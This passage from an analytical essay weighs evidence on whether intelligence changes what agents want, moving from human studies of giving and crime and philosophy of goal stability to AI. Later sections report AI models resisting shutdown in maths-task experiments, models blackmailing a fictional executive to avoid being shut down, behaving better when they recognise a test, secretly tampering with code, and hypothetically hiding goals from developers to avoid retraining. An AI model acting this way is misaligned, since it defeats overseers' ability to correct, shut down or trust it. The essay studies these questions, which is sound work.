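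Other experiments have had conflicting results. In the manuscript of *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) list four laboratory studies in which more intelligent people gave less, two that found no link and three in which more intelligent people gave more. Proto and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one person decides how much money to send a partner, who then decides how much to send back. People with higher IQs sent more when they went first, although a purely selfish player would send nothing. When they chose second, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

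We should expect mixed results if these games measure two things at once. A player defects only if she sees that defecting would bring her more money and cares more about the money than about the stranger. Intelligence clearly helps with the first. Sharing the money is better evidence of concern for others when the player noticed she could keep it than when she didn't.

### Giving, voting and volunteering

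In the largest study outside the laboratory, Elinder and Erixson linked the military intelligence tests of about 1.2 million Swedish men to later official records. The records showed whether each man gave at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015, voted in the 2009 European election and had an environmentally friendly car in his household. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have such a car.

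These are relative increases. About 17% of the men had given to charity, so a 40% increase would raise the share to about 24%. The link held across the whole range of scores, and men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest.

Richer people can give more easily, and parents who value education may also teach their children to give. Elinder and Erixson addressed this in a 2023 manuscript of the study by comparing twin brothers, and also allowed for differences in personality. The table shows how much more likely a man was to do each thing listed, per extra standard deviation of test score.

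| Behaviour | All men | Compared with twin brother |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an environmentally friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Family background seems to explain about a third of the link with giving and nearly two-thirds of the link with voting. Since the pairs included fraternal twins, genes could still explain part of the rest. Adjusting for the twins' income, education, marriages and children made little further difference. This is evidence against the idea that intelligent men give more mainly because they earn more or because they learned to at university.

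*Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, which covers 76 countries, found that people with higher incomes more often reported giving money, volunteering and helping strangers, although they trusted other people less. People from higher social classes also tend to help slightly more than people from lower classes when others can see them, but there is hardly any difference in private. Researchers who don't account for income and social class could therefore easily mistake their effects for those of intelligence.

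The Swedish measures are better at showing whether men did something than how much good it did or why they did it. A rich man who gives $20 counts as a giver, but a poor man who spends every evening looking after his sick brother doesn't. People also vote in their own interests. The main measure for cars treats a man who sells his car and cycles to work the same as one who drives an old diesel. Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that these behaviours are only partly prosocial.

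Some direct evidence about wanting to help comes from a survey of 581 of the men. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher on altruism. Reasoning may have widened their concern for others, as the philosopher Peter Singer suggests can happen, or they may have had a better idea of which answer sounds good. The same doubt applies to a survey of 759 Chinese students in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023). Intelligence test scores correlated at 0.29 with how helpful the students said they were, and empathy accounted for more than a quarter of the link. But among students who rated themselves as especially mindful, the more intelligent reported helping less.

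There is less evidence on volunteering. Elinder and Erixson mention a survey in which people with better literacy volunteered more than others with the same education. But literacy is only part of intelligence, and charities that need people to write letters or keep accounts may try harder to recruit more literate people.

### Crime

Elinder and Erixson also cite research on a link between higher intelligence and less crime. Such a link would be hard to interpret for the same reasons as the findings on giving, and also because official records count only the people the police catch. Suppose two groups of 1,000 men each include 100 thieves, but the police catch half the thieves in one group and a quarter in the other. The records would show 50 thieves in the first group and 25 in the second, although the groups are equally honest. If cleverer thieves are better at avoiding arrest, convictions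 will exaggerate any difference in honesty.

Even a real difference in crime might not come from a difference in kindness. A man with a good job and a clean record has more to lose by stealing a car. If he is also better at foreseeing arrest, he may stay honest for selfish reasons, like a player who cooperates because the game will probably continue. He might steal if he were sure nobody would find out. To distinguish kindness from self-interest, researchers would need to compare people with similar prospects and chances of being caught, and preferably ask them anonymously what they had done.

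### Helping well

People who put unusual effort into helping strangers don't all do it in the same way. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general public. The effective altruists said they gave away about 16% of their income, the organ donors 10% and the public 4%.

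The effective altruists did better than the public on reasoning problems, including questions designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The organ donors did worse than the public on those questions but better on another set of reasoning problems. They stood out mainly for empathy. So people can be exceptionally generous without being exceptionally good at reasoning.

Reasoning was more clearly linked to where people sent their help. In one task, participants repeatedly divided money between more and less effective charities. Better reasoners in both groups of altruists chose the more effective charities more often, as the usefulness claim predicts for people who already want to do good. Law and colleagues found no clear link among the general public. They measured reasoning and willingness to think hard, but did not use full intelligence tests. Joining the effective altruists may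 also teach people to think about charity this way.

The results are also a small test of whether moral reasoning improves conduct. Among the general public, better reasoners thought more highly of people who helped many distant strangers instead of fewer people close to them, but didn't report giving more money themselves. Among the effective altruists, people who were more willing to change their minds in response to evidence reported giving and volunteering less. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning sometimes makes people think harder about what else they could do with the money.

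A donor can give less and still do more good. If she halves her donation but finds a charity that achieves three times as much with each pound, she does one and a half times as much good as before. But if she puts off giving until she is certain she has found the best charity, she may help nobody.

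## Whether intelligence changes what people want

A woman gives £500 a year to her local hospital. Then she reads how much illness the same money could prevent in a poorer country, and starts giving it to a malaria charity instead. If she always wanted to relieve as much suffering as she could, she has changed only her plan. Perhaps she believed she cared mainly about her own town, and has realised that suffering always upset her wherever it happened. In that case she has discovered what she already wanted. Or perhaps she did care only about her neighbours and now cares about strangers too, which would be a new final goal.

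Her bank statements would look the same in each case, but only a new final goal would count against the stability claim. Bostrom's argument doesn't cover plans, which he expects an intelligent agent to revise routinely as it learns more. Clever people may well change their plans more often because they notice sooner when a plan is failing, and an observer could easily mistake this for a change in their final goals.

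One rough test is to ask what the woman would have said beforehand. If she would have agreed that she should switch to a foreign charity if it relieved more suffering, the reading changed only her plan. If she would have said, sincerely, that foreigners were not her concern, then either her goal has changed or she was mistaken about what she wanted, and the test can't show which.

### Coming to love a child

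Bostrom gives a clearer example, in which a woman has a child, expecting to come to love it. A few years after the birth, she might give up almost anything for the child, as she foresaw.

An older goal may still explain her decision. Bostrom suggests that she may want to be a person who loves someone in this way, or to have the experiences and social role of a parent, which she can't have without the change. But she will probably go on loving the child even if parenthood turns out to be lonely and dull. So people can acquire a final goal for instrumental reasons and keep it after those reasons have gone.

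She also accepts that she will later work against some of her present goals. If she loves sailing, she can foresee that the child will take most of her weekends and that she won't mind as much as she would now. Intelligence may help her predict this, but it probably has much less to do with her love for the child, which comes from biology and years of caregiving.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

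The argument for the stability claim is that an agent judges a change of goals by its current goals, and by that standard the change is usually a loss. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström say only that an AI's old goal is "likely to come out on top" when the AI compares it with a new one (*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, 2020).

Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to lose his ideals as he gets older. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. He can't keep his ideals from fading, so he tries to make sure the peasants get the land anyway. Such a plan takes foresight, which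 is a reason to expect more intelligent people to be better at making one if they want to.

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose:

- Social signalling. Other people may deal more readily with an agent whose goals they can see and trust. A shopkeeper who values honesty for its own sake may get better terms from suppliers than one who is honest only when it pays.
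- Social preferences. Others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may have reason to please or to thwart them.
- Preferences about its own goals. A man may want to be someone whom compassion moves, and not just someone who behaves kindly.
- Storage costs. A goal takes up memory and processing. An agent with little of either might drop a detailed set of preferences about the treatment of dragons, since it will almost certainly never need them.

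Häggström gives an extreme example of social preferences. A powerful AI captures a weaker one that wants only paperclips, reads its source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the prisoner refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will make and preserve a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The prisoner works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. A human prisoner, such as a heretic ordered to change his faith, could say the words but couldn't change his beliefs just by deciding to.

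In this example, the agent replaces its old goal because doing so serves that goal. The same is true of Bostrom's other cases, so they are exceptions to the claim that goals stay stable but not to the reasoning behind it.

People often don't reason about their goals like this and, as Bostrom remarks, let their values drift. Häggström thinks our flexibility may be a symptom of confusion rather than superior intelligence. People search for the meaning of life, try out one goal after another, and are easy to influence. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent of the single-minded machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Nobody would attribute the addict's steadiness to intelligence, so even if very intelligent machines would keep their goals, we can't assume that a person with steady goals is intelligent.

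### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that supporters of the convergence thesis are concerned with means-rationality, which requires an agent to serve only the goals it has. On their view, Marian therefore makes no mistake when she lets her wish for a blue wall lapse overnight.

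One objection is that Marian chose to give up her goal on the first day, while she still wanted the wall blue. Throwing her brushes in the river that day would have been irrational, even though she didn't need them until the next morning. Southan and colleagues agree about the brushes but think goals are different. If she threw away her brushes, she would wake up still wanting a blue wall and unable to paint it, but if she gave up the goal, she would no longer have a goal she could fail to achieve.

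This defence makes irrationality depend on whether someone later fails at a goal they still have, which seems wrong. A man who writes a careless will may be dead, and so have no goals, by the time his daughter loses the house he meant her to have, but he was still careless when he wrote it. The test should be whether he took the steps his goal required while he had it, and Marian failed that test on the first day.

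Some notation helps to show what is at issue. Let sₜ be the state of the world on day t, and let Vₜ be the agent's values on that day, with V₀ standing for its values today. An agent could judge the future in either of these ways:

By today's values: Σₜ V₀(sₜ)

By the values it will have on each day: Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)

Suppose a blue wall is worth 10 to Marian today, and she has a 90% chance of finishing it if she keeps her goal. If she drops the goal, tomorrow she will want only a cup of tea, which she is certain to get and will then value at 10. She doesn't care about tea today, so by today's values keeping the goal is worth 9 and dropping it is worth 0. If she instead judges each choice by the values she would have tomorrow after making it, keeping the goal is still worth 9, but dropping it is worth 10. An agent that always judged in the second way would have reason to look for goals that are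 easy to satisfy.

Southan and colleagues claim only that means-rationality doesn't forbid Marian to drop her goal, not that she should drop it. They could add that she may have other reasons to keep it, for example if giving up an old friendship would leave her lonely. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to keep them than to change them, but this doesn't settle the matter, because he judges the outcomes by the agent's current desires.

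People want to keep some of their desires but not others. A father would refuse a pill that made him stop caring whether his daughter was safe, even if it left him perfectly content. He may not mind that he could lose his taste for gin by next year, because he wants gin in the future only if he still likes it then. He might pay for a pill that ended his craving for cigarettes. The stability claim fits his concern for his daughter but not his desire for gin or cigarettes. Whether it fits depends on the kind of desire, and a more intelligent father would presumably make the same choices.

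### Müller and Cannon on reflection

Müller and Cannon think intelligent agents can also ask whether their goals are worth having. They criticise a common argument that AI could destroy humanity, which they believe uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that a machine would escape human control because it had more of the general intelligence that humans have. Another is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they find plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has. They therefore consider the argument invalid.

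Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning, and let the child win.

Neither example clearly involves a new final goal. The general wanted to win the war all along, so she has changed only her plan. The chess player probably wanted the child to be happy before they set up the board.

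Müller and Cannon's example of a machine that plays the board game Go is stronger. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it can't win if it is turned off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't seem to expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its insights should stop there. They add that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so nobody can say that intelligent agents never do.

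Müller and Cannon complain that some thoughts are supposed to be "accessible" to the machine and others are not. Häggström answers that "accessible" could mean either that the machine can consider a thought or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligent machine could consider any thought that a human can, but it wouldn't necessarily accept it, because intelligence also helps an agent reject falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the machine should accept that keeping a promise is better than breaking it depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine is right to reject the claim when both choices lead to the same number of wins. If it means something else, such as "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that keeping the promise is better and still not care.

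The biologist Patrik Lindenfors put a similar question to Häggström, asking why a very intelligent paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up".

This reply is too easy, because if every change of heart reveals an older and deeper goal, nothing people did could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", because his answer assumes that stable final goals of this sort are possible.

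He also says he would be wrong if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Followers of Kant and David Hume disagree about the last one, because Kant thought that more rational beings are better motivated to act morally, while Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Ordinary experience suggests that moral knowledge doesn't compel people, at least, since many sincerely believe they should visit an elderly aunt but don't go.

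A commenter in the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* sides with Hume. The commenter thinks ethical reasoning means weighing some of one's desires against others, and that it can't create new ones. If someone said it was ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, we would ask why and expect an answer that appealed to something we already cared about.

This also suggests why Müller and Cannon are right that the man brought up to count grains of sand could give it up. He would get bored and lonely, his back would hurt, and he might see other people enjoying themselves. Reflection would help him notice how much he was missing. But people's ability to abandon a strange goal may depend on having many others, and a mind that wanted only to count sand would have no other goal to weigh against counting.

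### Singer's widening circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning has gradually led people to care about more of the world. He starts with the concern that humans and other social animals have for relatives and for those who return favours. People who live together also have to justify their actions to one another. "It benefits me" won't persuade the neighbours, so people have to offer reasons that their neighbours could accept too, which means treating their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. It then becomes hard to explain why a stranger's interests should count for less, and the same question arises about animals that can suffer. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because it may take people much further than they intended to go when they started.

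Singer's argument extends a concern people already have by appealing to their wish to be consistent, so it doesn't require anyone to acquire a wholly new desire. The strength of that wish varies a great deal. The argument works on people who have already claimed to be fair, but a determined egoist can avoid the escalator altogether. He doesn't contradict himself if he says that his pain matters to him and yours matters to you.

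History also fits the idea only in part. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships after he became a Christian. He published his attack on the slave trade in 1788, more than thirty years after his last voyage and a year after campaigners in London founded a society to abolish it. He was presumably no cleverer in old age than at sea. Part of the change was in the people around him, who were now making the case against the trade and were ready to listen to it.

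Intelligent people can also exclude others from their moral concern. Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates. Even when reasoning changes people's opinions, it may not change their behaviour. In a study by Law and colleagues, members of the public who reasoned better thought more highly of helping distant strangers, but they didn't report giving more.

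### Zapffe and Benatar

Singer's argument gives people more to care about. Two other philosophers have argued that clear thinking should lead people to stop having children.

In his essay *The Last Messiah* (1933), the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe describes human consciousness as overdeveloped, like the antlers of a prehistoric deer that grew too heavy to carry. People foresee their own deaths and want a meaning and a justice that they can't find in the world. Zapffe thinks most people cope by limiting what they think about. They push disturbing thoughts away, attach themselves to something that feels secure, such as God or the state, or keep themselves busy. A few turn their distress into art. He concludes that humanity should stop reproducing and die out.

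In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar relies on an argument about harm, comparing a world where a person exists with one where that person never does.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is missing out. Someone who never exists avoids the pain and isn't deprived of the pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, because it has a disadvantage and no real advantage compared with never existing.

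He supports the table with other beliefs that it would explain. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to suffer terribly, but few think they have a duty to create a child merely because it would be happy. A critic can instead explain these beliefs by saying that duties not to cause harm are stronger than duties to provide benefits. The critic can also object that if absent pleasure is merely "not bad" because nobody misses it, absent pain should be merely "not good to anyone" for the same reason. The argument also implies that it would be better not to start a life of eighty happy years if it included a single pinprick, which many people will take as proof that one of the premises is false.

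Both philosophers appeal to a wish nearly all parents already have, to spare their children suffering. A couple who decide against a baby after reading Benatar haven't necessarily acquired a new final goal. They have accepted a claim about what would happen to the child, and their wish to spare it suffering has outweighed their wish to be parents, which may still last all their lives.

Reasoning can turn someone against having children without making them careless of their own life. Benatar distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, and holds that people who already exist usually have an interest in staying alive. Zapffe had no children, but he was a keen mountaineer and lived to 90.

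### Intelligence, culture or temperament

Understanding Benatar's table takes some ability, but accepting it seems to depend on something else, since most philosophers who know the argument reject it, and they understand it as well as those who accept it. People can also give up having children without a philosophical argument. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, renounced sex and childbearing for religious reasons, and their communities included farmers and carpenters as well as scholars of scripture.

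Temperament probably matters a good deal. A gloomy reader and a cheerful one may both follow every step of Zapffe's essay and still disagree about whether it describes life accurately. People with higher childhood IQs tend to be less pessimistic in later life, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence itself led people to Zapffe's view. He could answer that clever people are also better at distracting themselves, but that would make his account very hard to test.

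Culture determines which arguments people hear and what they risk by agreeing. A woman in a village where everyone marries at 18 may never hear anyone defend childlessness, and she would need unusual independence to choose it. The British people in Kanazawa's study who said early in adult life that they wanted no children were born in 1958, so they can't have got the idea from Benatar's 2006 book.

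An experiment could help separate these influences. Researchers could measure people's intelligence, outlook and values, give them all the same argument, and measure their values again a week and a year later. They would also need to ask what each person would give up for the new goal, because agreeing on a questionnaire is easy. If more intelligent people changed their values more than less intelligent people who had understood the argument equally well, intelligence would seem to do more than help people follow it. If outlook or friends' opinions predicted the change better, intelligence would matter mainly because people need enough of it to understand the argument.

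### Value drift and selection

In a 2023 LessWrong post, a writer called bhauth proposed that value drift limits human intelligence, because cleverer people are more likely to end up with values unlike those that helped their ancestors leave descendants. If so, natural selection would stop favouring greater intelligence once the loss from drift outweighed the gains from being cleverer.

Suppose a new gene makes its carriers cleverer, and 10% more of them than of other people live long enough to have children. If the gene also leads 5% of those survivors to lose interest in having children, carriers have about 1.05 times as many children as other people (1.10 × 0.95), and the gene spreads. If 15% lose interest, carriers have about 0.94 times as many (1.10 × 0.85), and the gene becomes rarer. The gain and the loss balance when about one survivor in eleven loses interest.

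The mechanism could work, but there are other possible explanations, since large brains also use a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous. It would also have had to operate long before modern contraception, among people whose values nobody recorded, so birth rates in rich countries today are a poor test of it. Some of what looks like drift in what people want today is people satisfying old desires without having the children that used to result.

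Selection can act on values as well as on intelligence, as Hanson predicts it will. If it made clever people want children more, drift would become less common, and intelligence could start to rise again. So drift might slow the growth of intelligence for a long time without permanently limiting it.

The philosopher Nick Land takes this idea much further. On a view drawn from his work, what minds want for its own sake began as something that helped their ancestors survive and grow. Minds that pursue anything else lose ground to minds that don't, so in the long run selection pushes minds towards survival and growth as ends in themselves. Bhauth and Land both expect drifting values to conflict with selection, but bhauth proposes that this conflict holds intelligence back, while Land expects the stray values to disappear.

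A remark that Häggström credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong helps compare these positions. An agent's final goal may change as the agent reflects, and the positions differ on which goals it could settle on. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal. If every sufficiently intelligent agent must discover and obey one true morality, it could settle on only one. Armstrong's remark also allows for a limited range of goals. Land's view would fit there, with a small range centred on survival and growth, but in his view competition would bring minds to those goals whether or not they reflect.

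Land's argument is strongest when different goals lead to different behaviour. Suppose two families each earn 5% a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of its income on music, so its wealth grows at 4%. After a century, the first family has about 132 times what it started with and the second about 51 times. If wealth decided whose children survived, families that spend money on music would become rare.

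But a third family might want to build the finest concert hall in the world a hundred years from now. Until then, it would reinvest everything and grow exactly as fast as the family that wanted only to grow. Selection would favor neither family before the hall was built, because survival and growth are useful to both. This is an example of the convergence thesis, and it weakens Land's conclusion, since competition may reward agents for acting as if growth were their final goal without making it their final goal. His view also requires that children or copies resemble their parents and that competition continue, since an agent without rivals could spend its wealth on music without being outgrown.

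## What the human evidence says about machines

Natural selection shaped the desires of everyone in the studies of lifespan, family size and generosity, but it had no direct part in making AI systems, which companies train on text, examples and rewards. People on both sides of the argument about AI still use evidence about humans to predict how machines will behave. Some hope that a machine cleverer than anyone alive will behave better than any of us, because people with higher test scores commit fewer crimes and give more to charity. Others fear AI because humans used their intelligence to dominate every other large animal. Both groups extend a human pattern to something that differs from humans in at least four ways.

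First, the human data cover a limited range of intelligence. In the Swedish register study, each extra standard deviation of intelligence made men about 40% more likely to give to charity, and 17% of all the men gave. If the same increase continued, the share would reach 100% at a little over five standard deviations above the average and could rise no further. The pattern therefore has to change somewhere beyond the data, but we can't tell from the data whether giving would level off or decline.

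People with very different intelligence scores also want much the same things. Nearly all of them like company, dislike pain and care what their families think of them. A machine could differ from every human in both what it wants and how well it plans.

People also depend on one another all their lives, whereas a machine depends on people for electricity and repairs only until it can get these some other way.

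Hardly anyone gets the chance to seize power over everyone else and keep it safely, so we know little about what intelligent people in general would do with such a chance. The few who have had one are a poor sample, because most of them had spent years trying to get it.

These differences also weaken the argument for fearing intelligent machines. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends on human decisions, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that such comparisons always involve two evolved species, and that the urge to dominate came from evolution.

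### The argument from crime

In online debates about the orthogonality thesis, some people cite the lower crime rate among those who score high on intelligence tests as evidence that intelligence itself makes agents safer. One critic replied that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but nobody should therefore trust an untested rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V. The other side answered that large rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, so engineers test them more thoroughly. Nobody tests clever people more thoroughly, so their better behaviour needs a different explanation.

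The lower crime rate among more intelligent people may have little to do with kindness, since they can often get what they want legally and have more to lose from a conviction. These reasons would apply to a machine only if harmless methods served its goals as well as harmful ones, or if it had something to lose.

### Machines without a drive to live

People have a drive to stay alive even when survival serves none of their plans. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no such drive. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food or it dies. Selection therefore gave animals warnings of danger, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry. A language model doesn't maintain itself. Technicians supply its electricity and cooling, and if the power fails, the program stops and does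 nothing to restore it. Its goals come from whoever types a request.

Heylighen also thinks Bostrom's two theses don't apply to these systems. A language model learns facts and values from the same human writing, so he expects its intelligence to come with roughly human values. He argues that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible answer. He adds that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips couldn't work out how to remove every obstacle to making them. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go about 4 × 10⁸⁸ different ways, and the real world offers far more possibilities.

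This arithmetic rules out perfect planning, but humans don't plan perfectly either. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. A person can lock the front door without listing everything that might go wrong in the house, and an agent could likewise deal with an immediate obstacle without listing every other one.

Heylighen's point about values is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds in general, not only those that companies build from human writing. That writing also poses a problem for his claim about survival, because it is full of people who are afraid to die. A system that absorbs human values from it might absorb that fear too. Heylighen would call the fear an acquired preference with no bodily need behind it, but it could still affect what the system does.

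### Domesticated machines

Competition might later give AI systems a survival drive, even if today's systems lack one. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI because AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and new ones inherit features from old ones. He expects selection to favour selfish systems, as it usually does among animals.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions, yet breeders made many breeds gentle by killing dogs that attacked people or stopping them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing with other programs in the wild.

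Boudry and Friederich think AI could still be dangerous. An army could select the deadliest systems, just as people have bred dogs to fight. A system that began to copy itself without human supervision would have "gone feral", and selection could then favour whatever spread and survived best.

Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. A dog doesn't know that growling will keep it from being bred, but a capable AI system might work out what its developers were looking for and hide its other traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But a system without selfish aims could also have a reason to deceive. If it cared only about winning at Go, it might hide this from developers who would retrain it, because retraining would lead to fewer wins. Boudry and Friederich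 deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, so their argument doesn't address this possibility.

### A reason to survive without a drive

On Bostrom's argument, an AI system asked to label 10,000 photographs by Friday has a reason to stay on until then, whether or not it minds being switched off. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, likewise explains self-protective behaviour in AI systems as a by-product of trying to finish a task.

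Heylighen could be right about evolution and still be wrong to dismiss self-preservation in machines. To resist shutdown for an instrumental reason, a system needs a goal that lies in the future, an understanding that shutdown would interfere with that goal, a means of preventing shutdown, and no stronger reason to allow it, none of which requires an evolved drive.

In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry objects that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. That is true, but a chess program represents only the board, so it has no information about being switched off and no move that would prevent it. A system that can read a company's email and run commands on its computers may be able to learn of a planned shutdown and act to prevent it.

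Boudry's better argument is that developers could give a system goals that apply only while it is running and are always subject to further instructions. If a system's goal is to label photographs until someone tells it to stop, stopping it doesn't conflict with that goal. But developers instil goals through training, and a system may learn a slightly different goal from the one they intended, like the program that learned to collect keys as well as open chests. Experiments are therefore needed to help establish whether Boudry's solution works.

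### Shutdown tests

Thorstad describes the most thorough of these experiments, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

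Instructions made a large difference. When a message told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. (Chin gives a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction, which is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's figures.)

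If more capable models resist more, the problem could grow. But two of the three models came from one company, and Chin reports that models from Anthropic and Google almost always complied in an earlier round of the tests. Training may therefore matter as much as capability, and thirteen models are too few to separate their effects. Companies have released more capable models since these tests, so the rates may be different now.

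Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one kind of task and put no one at risk of harm. A model that continues a maths quiz when it should have stopped might still stop if continuing would injure someone.

### To survive or to finish the task

A clerk who refuses to leave the office at closing time may love the office or want to finish a letter. Her manager could find out which by asking her again once the letter is sent.

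Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda recreated the maths test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown matters more than the maths | 100% |
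| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the maths | 100% |

The 7% figure is too high as a measure of the model's resistance, because it includes any delay, even an attempt to hand in answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs of each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test GPT-5 or Grok 4.

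After finishing the maths, the models let the shutdown go ahead every time. A system trying to survive would have had as much reason to resist then as before, but one trying only to finish would have had no reason left, like the old composer once his symphony was in print. The models' behaviour therefore suggests that they had resisted in order to finish.

The models may still have a weak preference for survival that clear instructions outweigh, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs also doesn't prove that it never happens. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million runs.

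Some of the resistance may have come from a misunderstanding. In 33% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply at once, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. The figure was 89% when it had been told beforehand to allow shutdown. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the game.

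Schlatter's team at Palisade Research found that models resisted shutdown more when they were told they would never run again. Chin reports that the team called this survival behaviour, although it doesn't claim that the models care about existing. A system whose only goal was to finish its task would also have more reason to resist a permanent shutdown than a temporary one, because it could finish the task after a temporary one.

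Readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disagreed about how reassuring the results were. One argued that the models had worked out that staying on would help them finish, just as the convergence argument predicts, but gave clear instructions more weight. On this view, unclear instructions were the wrong explanation. A defender of the post argued that if models have only the goals they receive in a conversation, and none that they bring to every conversation, developers can add a rule that shutdown always comes first. The critic replied that a system without lasting goals could still be dangerous, because it could have a different goal every day and discover each day that staying on was useful.

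Both could be right about current models. They disagree about whether models will keep putting a plain instruction ahead of the task as developers train them on longer and harder tasks. Palisade has suggested that rewarding models mainly for correct answers in maths and coding may teach them to work around obstacles, including instructions. If so, the training that makes models more useful could also make plain instructions a weaker safeguard.

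These tests are in one respect better evidence for the pursuit claim than human behaviour is, because a love of life can usually explain why people try to survive. If language models have no drive to survive, a model that resists shutdown only until it has finished its task is keeping itself running as a means of finishing that task.

But imitation is another possible explanation. In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in a fictional office. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models tried to blackmail him. Boudry thinks they were continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail. One reader of the Google DeepMind post noted that models in Anthropic's tests seemed to resist shutdown even without a specific goal. Imitation or a preference for survival could explain that, but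 a wish to finish a task could not.

Chin reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. If models behave better when their reasoning treats a situation as a test, developers who choose the best-behaved models may be selecting partly for ability to recognise tests. Anthropic has since reported that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. But Chin reports that Anthropic's researchers still found other problems in high-pressure tests, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

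### Reasoning and cooperation

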